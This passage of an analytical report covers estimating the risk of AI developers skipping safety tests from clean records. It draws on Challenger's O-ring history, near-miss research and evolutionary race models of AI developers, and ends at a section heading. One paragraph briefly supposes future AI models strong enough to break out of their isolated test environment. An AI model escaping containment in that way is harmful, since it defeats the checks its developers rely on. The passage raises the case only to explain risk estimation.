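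In the invented log, developer C skipped sixteen tests without a disaster, which gives an exact upper bound of 17% on C's q. For A, with two violations, the bound is 78%, which rules out very little. Pooling all 26 violations gives a bound of 11%, if they are equally dangerous. The chance that 26 violations would cause no disaster is 97% if q is 0.1%, 77% if it is 1% and 26% if it is 5%. The log therefore does little to settle which value is right, although they imply very different future risks.

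### From a bound to an estimate

An upper bound is not a best guess. To get one, a modeller can use Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior (how plausible each value of q seemed before the record) and updates it with what happened. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n harmless trials, it gives

risk of the next trial = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

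chance of surviving m more trials = (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

After a developer has committed 24 harmless violations, the next one carries a 1/26 (3.8%) risk of an accident, and the chance of getting through 25 more without an accident is 25/50, or one half.

These answers depend heavily on the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) compares several priors that statisticians use to express ignorance. After 24 clean trials, the estimated risk is 3.8% with the uniform prior, 2% with one common alternative and zero with another. The uniform prior isn't neutral either, because it gives a 50% chance that q is above one half, which few people would believe about a skipped safety test.

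Winkler and colleagues recommend using whatever is already known. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent, which makes organs visible on scans, and none has a serious reaction. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's rate. But someone who beforehand expected the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, and was 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%, would now estimate the risk at 0.022%. AI developers have no equivalent of the old agent, so they still have to use judgment to choose a prior, and it is sensible to show the results for several.

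*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that when a modeller combines several upper bounds in place of estimates, the pessimism compounds. Suppose thirty violations each exposed a developer to the same ten hazards and none caused a disaster. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 10% for each hazard, and combining the ten gives a bound of 65% on the risk of disaster from the next violation. Applying the rule once, to disasters of any kind, gives 10%.

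### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and the designers did not expect hot gas to reach them.

Hot gas reached the booster O-rings on the shuttle's second flight. The table traces the damage described in *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the Rogers Commission's official report on the Challenger accident.

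| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas burned 0.053 inches into an O-ring | NASA left it out of the next flight's top-level readiness review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | NASA accepted some erosion on future flights |
| January 1985 | Problems in four joints after the coldest launch so far | Officials judged the condition acceptable |
| April 1985 | Erosion of 0.171 inches, and one ring failed to seal | NASA imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

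The argument in 1984 was that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and that a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed in a laboratory test, a margin of about 5%. The damage in April 1985 was almost twice the supposed maximum, although it occurred in a different type of joint, where the booster meets its nozzle.

NASA also misread its own data on temperature before Challenger's last flight, which launched with its joints at 31°F. The night before the launch, managers compared the temperatures of flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern, but they left out the undamaged flights. By the Commission's count, all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or warmer. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300.

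According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, warned Marshall officials that the cold could cause a disaster, but Thiokol executives and Marshall managers rejected a delay. The Commission found in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* that the people who made the final decision did not know about the recent O-ring problems or Thiokol's first written advice against launching.

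The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, criticized this reasoning in an appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Officials had noted that erosion went only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

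He found similar reasoning about the shuttle's main engines. The US aviation regulator counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. Engineers had found many cracked blades, but NASA could still say no engine had failed if it counted only blades that broke completely. A developer can similarly keep a clean record by changing its definition of an accident.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. People come to treat an unsafe practice as normal because it does not cause a catastrophe straight away, and they miss or misinterpret the warnings that build up in the meantime. In her account, the people involved mostly followed NASA's procedures and did not think they were doing anything wrong. This affects counts of violations, because an organisation will not record practices it no longer recognises as violations.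 Many of the damaged flights complied with NASA's revised standards, although none complied with the original design.

### What 24 flights could show about the shuttle

Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Twenty-four successful flights did little to show which estimate was right, because they had a 99.98% chance of happening if the managers were right and a 79% chance if the engineers were. By the rule of three, it would take about 300,000 successful flights to support the managers' figure.

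Better evidence was available from earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets. NASA's range safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 of them and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman left out the early flights of new designs and thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable. He thought special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two such rockets, which doubles the risk.

The damaged O-rings were also better evidence of the danger than the number of successful flights. Suppose an analyst had split the risk into the chance of damage and the chance that damage leads to disaster in the days before Challenger's last launch. Seven of the 24 flights had damage, or 29%. None of those seven ended in disaster, so a uniform prior puts the chance of disaster on the next damaged flight at 1/9, or 11%. Multiplying the two gives a risk of about 3% for an average flight, close to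 the 1/26 from the simpler method. But on a day cold enough to make damage almost certain, the estimate rises to 11%.

NASA later worked out how dangerous the early shuttle flights had been, using a risk model that included what it had learned from losing Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. According to a newspaper report relayed in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), the risk was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen, ending with the one on which Challenger was lost. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014), a later paper on the same work, gives 1 in 12 for the first flight.

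With the newspaper's figures, the chance of 24 successes in a row was only about 7%. By those figures, even the engineers had been far too optimistic, and so is the uniform prior's estimate of 1 in 26. The reconstruction could be too pessimistic, since it implies an average of 2.6 shuttles lost in 25 flights, and NASA lost one. But it also implies about a one in four chance of losing at most one shuttle, so the record is consistent with the reconstruction.

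Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what even a detailed analysis would have predicted at the time, because nobody yet appreciated the main dangers. They found a similar gap in nuclear power, where a major US safety study predicted one core meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years and the world has had about one per 5,000.

The successful flights did not make the shuttle safer either. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. The risk fell in steps, mostly after the two accidents. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. But when NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the fuel tank, more debris hit the shuttle and the risk rose by about 80%. Earlier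 flights were then a poor guide to later ones, even though the shuttle looked much the same.

### Near misses that feel like successes

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. A sensible observer's response should depend on what the event reveals. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested how people actually respond.

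In one study, students and NASA staff and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. The manager with the near miss was rated about the same as the successful one, and both managers' ratings differed significantly from those of the manager who failed. An organisation that promotes people based on such ratings will reward some of them for being lucky.

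A second set of studies examined what people chose to do next. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data about failures and gave one of them an extra paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. The results suggested that they felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure was less likely. Their choice therefore did not seem to come from rationally lowering their estimate of the probability, as a Bayesian would, and showing people the correct probability may not be enough to change their behaviour.

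Expertise gives limited protection against becoming less careful after a near miss. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports that both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss.

How people interpret a near miss can change how careful they are afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people became complacent when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but took more care when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Without prompting, most people seem to take the first view. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for safety professionals, concludes from this research that people find near misses reassuring much more often than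 alarming.

### When one harmless violation leads to another

The formulas so far assume a fixed number of violations. But if a violation that causes no accident makes the next one more likely, that number depends on luck. The experiments do not measure how strong this effect is over many rounds, so the values used here are invented.

Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of breaking the rules in the first round, and each harmless violation raises that chance by five percentage points. If no violation causes a disaster, the expected number of violations after n rounds is 2 × (1.05^n − 1). Over 30 rounds that is about 6.6, compared with 3 if the chance stays at 10%. By the last round, the chance of a violation has risen to 41% on average.

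An inspector would struggle to notice this early. After ten rounds, the expected number of violations is 1.3 with the feedback and 1 without it, and chance alone produces much bigger differences between developers. If each violation carries a 5% chance of disaster, the risk over 30 rounds is about 27% with the feedback and 14% without. A modeller who measured the violation rate in the first ten rounds and assumed it would stay the same would miss much of the risk.

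A violation can also make later ones less likely. If a developer investigated every violation as a near-disaster, and each investigation lowered the chance of another violation by two percentage points, the expected number of violations over 30 rounds would be 2.3. Competition from rivals can raise the violation rate too, whatever a developer learns from its own record.

### Not knowing how dangerous a violation is

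If the probability q that a violation causes an accident is known, a clean record doesn't change the estimated risk of the next violation. Feynman compared flying with damaged O-rings to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next. A player who spins the cylinder before each shot faces a 1 in 6 risk every time, however many shots they have survived. If q is uncertain, each harmless violation makes lower values of q more plausible.

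Uncertainty about q also changes the total risk. If q is known to be 10%, twenty violations carry an 88% chance of disaster. If q is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, it still averages 10%, but the chance of disaster falls to 58%, the average of 18% and 98.5%. It falls because raising q from 10% to 19% adds only about 11 percentage points to a risk that was already high, while lowering q to 1% removes about 70. The same effect explains why 24 clean trials gave an even chance of surviving 25 more. If the risk were known to be exactly 1/26 each time, that chance would be only 38%.

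The table shows the risk of the next violation for a developer that has had no disaster so far.

| Harmless violations so far | q known to be 10% | q equally likely to be 1% or 19% at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 3.1% |
| 20 | 10% | 1.3% |

In the last column, a developer that reaches twenty harmless violations has good reason to feel safer, but it ran a 58% risk of disaster to get that evidence. Testing the system would have been a less risky way to learn whether it was dangerous.

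A modeller should therefore calculate the total risk for each plausible value of q and average the results, weighting each by how likely that value is. Using the average value of q overstates the total risk of repeated violations, while using the most likely value can understate it. If q is probably 1% but has a one in ten chance of being 50%, the risk is 5.9% for a single violation and 26% for twenty, compared with 18% for twenty if q were certainly 1%.

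### Violations that share a hidden fault

All of these calculations assume that violations are independent once q is given. But when a developer skips the same test on twenty similar versions of a system, the risks may be linked because the versions may share the same fault. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every version has a fault the test would have caught, and that this fault would cause a disaster the first time anyone used the system. The total risk is then 10% whether the developer skips the test once or twenty times, and a single harmless use shows that the fault is absent.

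Most faults need something to trigger them. The O-rings were much more likely to fail in cold weather, so the shuttle's warm flights gave little information about a cold one. Only four earlier flights had joints at 63°F or colder, and four flights without an accident leave an upper bound of 53% on the probability of an accident. No flight had launched with joints colder than 53°F, so there were no relevant trials for a launch at 31°F.

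Growing capability can have the same effect in AI. While models are too weak to break out of their isolated environment, a developer can skip the test for that ability any number of times without harm. Those violations provide almost no evidence about the risk of skipping the test on the first model that is strong enough. In the invented log, most of C's violations happened before B had skipped any tests, so C's clean record provides little evidence about the danger of B's later violations. A modeller should count only the trials in which the suspected fault could have caused a disaster. If only 5 of the 24 trials meet that condition, the uniform prior puts the risk of the next such trial at 1/7 instead of 1/26.

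Developers can also share faults, for example if they all use the same training method or monitoring software. Suppose three developers each run a 10% risk of disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 27%, and the chance of all three having one is 0.1%. If all the risk comes from one shared fault that affects all three at once, both figures are 10%. Compared with independent risks, a shared fault makes a disaster less likely but much harder to contain. It also means that three clean records give only as much evidence of safety as one.

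### Records that only survivors can keep

A disaster may remove the developer that caused it from the data. Suppose 1,000 developers each plan to break the rules twenty times, and each violation has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that puts the developer out of business. About 122 get through all twenty violations. A researcher who studies only these survivors finds more than 2,400 violations and no disasters. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.12% on the risk per violation, less than an eightieth of the true risk.

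Including the failed companies corrects the error. The 1,000 developers commit about 8,800 violations before they finish or fail, and about 880 of these cause a disaster, so the risk per violation is again 10%. The range safety officer's rocket figures avoided this problem because they included the rockets that failed. A survey of safety practices at today's leading AI companies would have the same problem if careless companies had already collapsed.

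Researchers cannot make this correction for a disaster that kills everyone, because anyone alive to examine the record will find that no such disaster has happened, whether the risk was high or low. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence from a clean record. People survive smaller failures and can record them, so escapes that developers contained and faults they caught late are better evidence about q than the absence of a catastrophe.

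## Adding rivals who gain by breaking the rules

Whatever it has learned from its own record, a developer may also skip a test because a rival that skips tests is about to overtake it. To include this, a modeller must specify what a developer earns against each kind of rival and how the developer changes its behaviour in response. The race model by Han and colleagues specifies both. Their full version also includes inspectors who can catch violators, but the calculations below leave inspections out.

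### What each developer earns

In each round, two developers split a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. A safe developer has speed 1 and pays c to follow the rules, while a violator has speed s. The main example sets b at 4, c at 1 and s at 1.5, which gives the same four payoffs per round as Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Two safe developers each get 2 from the market and keep 1 after the cost. A safe developer facing a violator gets 1/2.5 of the market, or 1.6, and keeps 0.6 after the cost, while the violator gets the other 2.4. Two violators get 2 each.

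The first developer to finish the work also wins a prize B of 10,000, and developers who tie split it. The work takes a safe developer W rounds and a violator W/s rounds, so a violator always beats a safe rival. At the end, a violator has probability p_r of losing everything it has earned.

Han and colleagues then average each developer's earnings over the rounds it took to finish. In a race of 100 rounds, two safe developers split the prize and each average 50 per round. Two violators split the same prize after about 67 rounds, so each averages 75 per round before accounting for the risk of disaster.

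The table gives the average payoff per round in this race when p_r is 60%. A conditionally safe developer starts safe and then copies its rival's last move.

| Strategy | Against always safe | Against always unsafe | Against conditionally safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51 | 0.6 | 51 |
| Always unsafe | 61 | 31 | 61 |
| Conditionally safe | 51 | 2 | 51 |

Retaliation achieves little here. A conditionally safe developer copies the violator from the second round onwards, but it never catches up after falling behind in the first, so it does not win the prize.

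### How a strategy spreads

The model doesn't assume that developers work out their best replies. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread because others copy them. In a simulated population of 100 developers, everyone races against everyone else in pairs. From time to time, one developer compares its average payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

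1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × difference in payoff))

The number β sets how strongly payoffs influence the choice, and the main example uses 0.1. If half the developers in the race above are always safe and half are always unsafe, the safe ones get an average payoff of about 26 and the unsafe ones about 46. A safe developer that compares itself with a violator then switches about 88% of the time, while a violator that compares itself with a safe developer switches 12% of the time. Developers also try a strategy at random now and then, so no strategy disappears permanently.

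Without running a simulation, we can use risk dominance to tell which of two strategies tends to win. (The "risk" is that of guessing wrongly what a rival will do, not the risk of disaster.) The risk-dominant strategy is the one with the higher average payoff when a developer is equally likely to meet a rival using either strategy. In a large population, a single developer using it is more likely to convert everyone else than a single developer using the other strategy would be.

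### Thresholds in a short race

In a short race, the prize is much larger than the income from the market, so we can leave that income out of the algebra. Let the prize divided by W be one unit per round.

If both developers are safe, each gets 1/2. If both break the rules, each gets s/2 and keeps it with probability 1 − p_r. The developers therefore earn more together by following the rules when

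1/2 > (1 − p_r) × s/2, which means p_r > 1 − 1/s

Whether safety spreads depends on a different comparison. A safe developer gets 1/2 against a safe rival and nothing against a violator. A violator gets s against a safe rival and s/2 against another violator, and keeps it with probability 1 − p_r. Safety is risk-dominant when

1/2 > (1 − p_r) × (s + s/2), which means p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

When s is 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, developers do better by breaking the rules, and imitation leads them to do so. Above 78%, they do better by following the rules and tend to follow them. Han and colleagues call the range between the thresholds the dilemma zone. In this zone, developers would all earn more if they all complied, but imitation leads them all to break the rules. Han and colleagues argue that regulation is useful only there. In their simulations, violators took over when the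 maximum risk was 60%, and the two safe strategies took over when it was 90%.

The thresholds differ because of the factor of 3. In a mixed population, a violator wins the whole prize against every safe rival, so it collects three times as much as a safe developer before speed and disaster are counted. Once everybody breaks the rules, that advantage disappears because there are no safe rivals to beat, but the risk of disaster remains.

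A larger speed advantage raises both thresholds. If violators move three times as fast, the dilemma zone runs from 67% to 89%. It is narrower than before because speed also makes rule-breaking more profitable for the developers as a group.

The 78% threshold applies to developers who imitate, and developers who calculate could behave differently. A lone violator gains only when (1 − p_r) × s is more than 1/2, so at s = 1.5 universal safety is an equilibrium whenever p_r is above 67%. But universal rule-breaking is also an equilibrium whenever p_r is below 100%. Even at 90%, a developer that expects its rival to break the rules does best to break them too, because a safe developer facing a violator gets almost nothing. Developers' beliefs about one another could therefore matter as much as the size of the risk.

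### More than two developers

With N developers, one violator is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones. A safe developer wins something only if everyone in its race is safe, and then it gets 1/N. A violator gets s if it is the only one, s/2 if there are two, and so on down to s/N. Risk dominance gives each of these cases equal weight, so safety spreads when

p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

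For five developers, H is about 2.28.

| Developers in the race | Safety is better for them together above | Safety spreads above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 78% |
| 3 | 33% | 88% |
| 5 | 33% | 94% |
| 10 | 33% | 98% |

The middle column stays the same because identical developers split the prize equally whether they are all safe or all unsafe. Extra rivals therefore don't change what is good for the group, but they do make it harder to achieve.

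### What the short-race thresholds depend on

The 33% threshold exists only because the model averages payoffs per round, and two violators win the same prize as two safe developers but sooner. If developers cared about their total winnings instead, two safe developers would share 10,000 for certain, and two violators would share it with probability 1 − p_r. Following the rules would be better for the group at any risk above roughly zero, and safe behaviour would spread whenever the risk was above 67%, whatever the speed advantage. There would be no range in which Han and colleagues say that regulators should leave violators alone.

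Averaging makes sense if a developer that finishes early goes straight on to another race with a similar prize, as a firm that releases a new product every year might. It makes less sense for a prize that can be won only once, such as being first to AGI. Finishing early is still worth something then, but there's no reason finishing in two-thirds of the time should make the prize worth exactly 1.5 times as much.

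A regulator would also need estimates of p_r and s to tell which side of a threshold an industry is on. With a dilemma zone as wide as 33% to 78%, a rough estimate of the risk might be enough. But the thresholds depend on s, so at a maximum risk of 50%, a group of developers gains from complying if violators are 1.5 times as fast and loses if they are three times as fast.

### The long race and the advice to take more risks

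The Conversation's plain-language account of the results, *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, calls short races "AI sprints" and long ones "AI marathons". In the model, they differ in whether the developers' income comes mainly from the prize or from the market. Over a million rounds, a prize of 10,000 is worth only 0.01 per round, so almost all of the developers' income comes from the market.

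Two safe developers now earn 1 each per round. Two violators earn 2 each and keep it with probability 1 − p_r. The developers are better off complying when 1 is more than 2 × (1 − p_r), or when p_r is above 50%. In general, the threshold is 2c/b, the cost of safety for both developers as a share of the market. The threshold doesn't depend on speed, because two equally fast violators split the market evenly.

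Always-safe developers do badly against violators, even in a long race. An always-safe developer earns 1 against another always-safe developer and 0.6 against a violator. Before accounting for the risk, a violator earns 2.4 against an always-safe developer and 2 against another violator. Always-safe behaviour spreads only when 1.6 is more than 4.4 × (1 − p_r), which means p_r must be above 64%.

Conditionally safe developers do much better, because losing ground in a single round hardly matters over a million. From the second round onwards, they earn the same 2 per round as the violator they are copying. In the preprint, they spread when

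1 + 2 > (1 − p_r) × (2 + 2), which means p_r > 25%

The advice to encourage risk-taking in long races comes from the gap between these thresholds. Between 25% and 50%, the threat of retaliation keeps developers following the rules, although they would earn more if they all broke them. At 40%, for example, they earn 1 each by following the rules and would average 1.2 if they all broke them. The journal version's abstract still gives this advice for some long races. In *Evolutionary game theory*, a short summary of the research, Han (2023) wrote that risk-taking in long races should be regulated for society's benefit, which seems to conflict with this advice.

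### A risk missing from the payoffs

The 25% threshold depends on the preprint's payoff matrix leaving out the risk that conditionally safe developers face when they break the rules. A conditionally safe developer that meets a violator breaks the rules in every round except the first. In a million-round race with s at 1.5, that is all but one of about 667,000 rounds, so under the share rule its risk of disaster is practically p_r. The matrix nevertheless gives it the full 2 per round. At a maximum risk of 40%, the violator averages 1.2 per round, while the conditionally safe developer gets 2. Conditionally safe developers spread at low levels of risk largely because they can break the rules without risking disaster.

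If they face the same risk as the violator, the condition becomes

1 + 2 × (1 − p_r) > 4 × (1 − p_r), which means p_r > 50%

This is exactly the threshold at which safety becomes better for the group, so the gap closes. At 40%, developers would drift towards breaking the rules without any encouragement, and would earn more by doing so. The next table applies the correction to races of different lengths, now including both the market and the prize.

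| Rounds | Safety is better for developers together above | Conditionally safe players spread above, in the preprint | The same, with their own risk included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 77% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 45% | 44% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 25% | 50% |

In the preprint, the two thresholds cross at around 10,000 rounds, and in longer races the advice switches from promoting safety to promoting risk. With the correction, the thresholds never cross. The advice at 10,000 rounds is still to promote safety, and at a million rounds there is almost no reason to promote either safety or risk.

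In a marathon, the conditionally safe developer earns its 2 per round by selling products it built without the required precautions, and it is hard to see why those would be safer than the violator's. The original payoffs might be defensible in a sprint, where a developer that loses the race arguably never releases its final system and so can't cause a disaster with it.

Even after the correction, the population can drift by chance between the always-safe and conditionally safe strategies when there are no violators, because developers using either strategy behave identically and earn the same. If p_r is between 50% and 64%, violators can then invade a population that has drifted towards unconditional safety, which is a reason to support safety. Strict inspections can also recreate a range in which developers would gain as a group from more violations, but only by deterring violations that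 would otherwise have been profitable.

### When a disaster also harms rivals

The results so far treat the risk as private, meaning that a disaster harms only the developer that causes it. The preprint's supplement also models disasters that harm a safe rival. This changes almost nothing in a short race, because a safe developer that has lost the prize has only 0.6 per round left to lose. In a long race, it makes conditionally safe behaviour harder to sustain, raising the threshold from 25% when the risk is private to 33% when the rival loses half its payoff and 50% when it loses everything. The preprint concludes that shared risk improves welfare in long races because it allows more beneficial innovation.

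Developers appear to become better off when their disasters do more damage, again because of the missing risk. When the rival loses everything, the supplement multiplies the conditionally safe developer's payoff by 1 − p_r, the factor it should have applied for that developer's own violations. The apparent benefit of sharing the risk is therefore the same correction as in the previous table.

The supplement also leaves out two effects that make shared risk more important than it appears.

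When two violators race, either could cause the disaster, but the supplement counts only one risk for each. If the two risks are independent and either disaster ruins both developers, each keeps its earnings with probability (1 − p_r)². At a maximum risk of 40%, that probability is 36% instead of 60%. Following the rules then becomes better for the group once the maximum risk exceeds 18% in a short race, instead of 33%, and 29% in a long race, instead of 50%. Counting only one risk would be right only if a single shared fault struck both violators at once.

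The model also assumes that nobody gets the prize when a violator's project fails. If the risk is private, a safe rival could carry on and win it a little later. Including this possibility changes the condition for safety to spread in a short race to

1/2 + p_r > (1 − p_r) × 3s/2

With s at 1.5, the threshold falls from 78% to 54%. If the disaster also ruins the safe rival, for example because governments then ban the technology, there is nothing left to win and the threshold returns to 78%. A developer therefore gains more from avoiding disaster when the risk is private than when it is shared.

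### Harm to everyone else

Social welfare in this model means the average payoff of the developers. The model leaves out the people who would lose their savings, health or lives in a disaster, so "better for society" here means more profitable for the industry.

A modeller can add outsiders without rebuilding the model. Let m be the outsiders' loss in a disaster, as a multiple of the violator's loss. In a long race, two violators then produce 2 × (1 − p_r) − 2 × m × p_r per developer, compared with 1 if both are safe. Setting these equal and solving for p_r gives the old threshold divided by 1 + m, and the same is true in a short race.

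| Outsiders' loss compared with the violator's | Short race: safety is better for society above | Long race: safety is better for society above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 50% |
| Equal | 17% | 25% |
| Nine times as large | 3% | 5% |

Outsiders' losses don't change the risk at which safety spreads, because developers copy whoever earns most and those losses aren't part of anyone's earnings. If outsiders lose nine times as much as the violator, the dilemma zone in a short race with two developers covers risks from 3% to 78%. Regulation would then be worth considering in most of the cases where it is inadvisable under the original model.

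The calculation leaves out anything outsiders gain from getting a technology sooner. Including that gain would raise the thresholds again, and it could be large for a medical system that saves lives every month. Fudenberg and Koh note that if the firms in their model took any account of losses to society, pacing would be easier to sustain and firms would be locked into racing in fewer cases.

### Choosing a level of safety once

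In two other well-known models, each developer chooses once how careful to be, and a disaster harms everyone. These models have no rounds and no violations to count.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman; technical report 2013, journal article 2016) models a race in which each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The winner's project ends in disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. This matches the share rule with a maximum risk of 100%, if a safety level of 0.7 means breaking the rules 30% of the time.

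Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so when μ is large, capability matters more than reducing safety. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins and has no reason to take risks.

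Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n equally careful teams lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. Against this, the team has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

safety level = μ ÷ (e × n)

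If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When μ and e are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

Information makes things worse. The table applies their formulas with μ at 2 and e at 1.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

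When capabilities are public, the leading team is only as careful as it can be without losing its lead. It can be fully safe if it is far ahead, but it has to take less care if a rival is close behind. Teams that know nothing about capabilities can't react to a close race, so they choose a level of safety that suits the average race. This finding is only about information on capability, and knowing how careful a rival is being might have a very different effect.

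Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three cases. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extended the model to winners who promise to give away part of their profits. Such a promise affects the competing teams just as a fall in enmity would. If the winner gives half its profits to causes that every team values as highly as its own profits, e falls from 1 to 0.5. For two teams with public capabilities, that lowers the risk in the table from 42% to 23%.

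In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, an industry has a fixed pool of resources. When more firms share it, they devote more of it to speed and less to safety, which makes doom more likely once AGI arrives. In Han and colleagues' model, extra rivals make it harder for safe behaviour to spread but don't change how dangerous a violation is.

Shared risk also explains why firms in this model may keep racing when AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda, one of the three economists, told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they are in the market, so they may as well take part and hope to win. Under private risk, a firm that expects a net loss from racing can avoid it by staying out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race as a decision about when to invest, describes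 a similar "suicide region" where competition pushes firms to deploy as fast as possible even though they expect a net loss.

The economists also found that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off. In Han and colleagues' short race, a safe developer can't influence a violator this way, because the always-unsafe strategy doesn't respond to anything a rival does.

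In some of these models, more competitors always mean more danger, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Polborn (2025) reached a more general result of this kind in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In his model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two competitors, but each additional competitor makes the players less reckless. Merging five developers into two would therefore increase recklessness in this model, but lower the risk of doom in the model Polborn later built with Bueno de Mesquita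 and Dziuda.

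## Checking how people and AI models behave in the race

The thresholds in the race models apply to simulated developers that copy whichever strategy earns more. Two studies in the summer of 2026 reported how people and language models behaved in such a race.

### What the players were told

For the first study, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants played in pairs as companies pursuing "technological supremacy". In each round, both chose at the same time, then saw each other's choice, progress and risk. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. This gives an average of nine rounds, although the instructions said ten because of an arithmetic mistake. The prize of 100 units was worth £2.

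The instructions included the share rule and the rule that only the winner, or both players after a tie, could suffer a setback. A player who finished behind kept their earnings from each round, no matter how often they had chosen Unsafe.

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, and each participant saw only one of these. After exclusions and dropouts, the main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions, all from the second round onwards.

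### The failed predictions and a later comparison

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected people's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis.

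| Maximum risk | Participants | Average share of Unsafe choices | Participants from South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 69% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 23% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 43% |

The difference between the 60% and 90% groups has an effect size, d, of −0.03, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread among participants. Researchers usually call 0.2 small. The two risk levels could still have different effects, because with groups of this size the 95% interval extends about six percentage points in either direction. It would be somewhat wider if it accounted for how paired players influence each other.

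The researchers added the 10% group later because they had noticed that many people started with Unsafe and then reacted to their rival, and a revised model predicted clearer differences at a lower risk. The 10% group chose Unsafe more often, with a d of 0.34 against the 60% group and 0.32 against the 90% group. Both differences were only just statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that the lower risk caused the difference. The 60% and 90% groups played between June and October 2024, and the 10% group started in November, so people were not randomly assigned to a risk level. The groups also differed in nationality, as the table shows, and 27% of the people recruited for the 10% group timed out before the race, compared with 12% and 17% in the other two.

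The differences are also no longer significant in a regression that adjusts for participants' backgrounds and for the links within pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that the history of the race explains later choices better than the maximum risk does. But the differences are not significant even when the regression leaves out the history, so the history cannot explain why they lose significance.

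### What a violation earns in nine rounds

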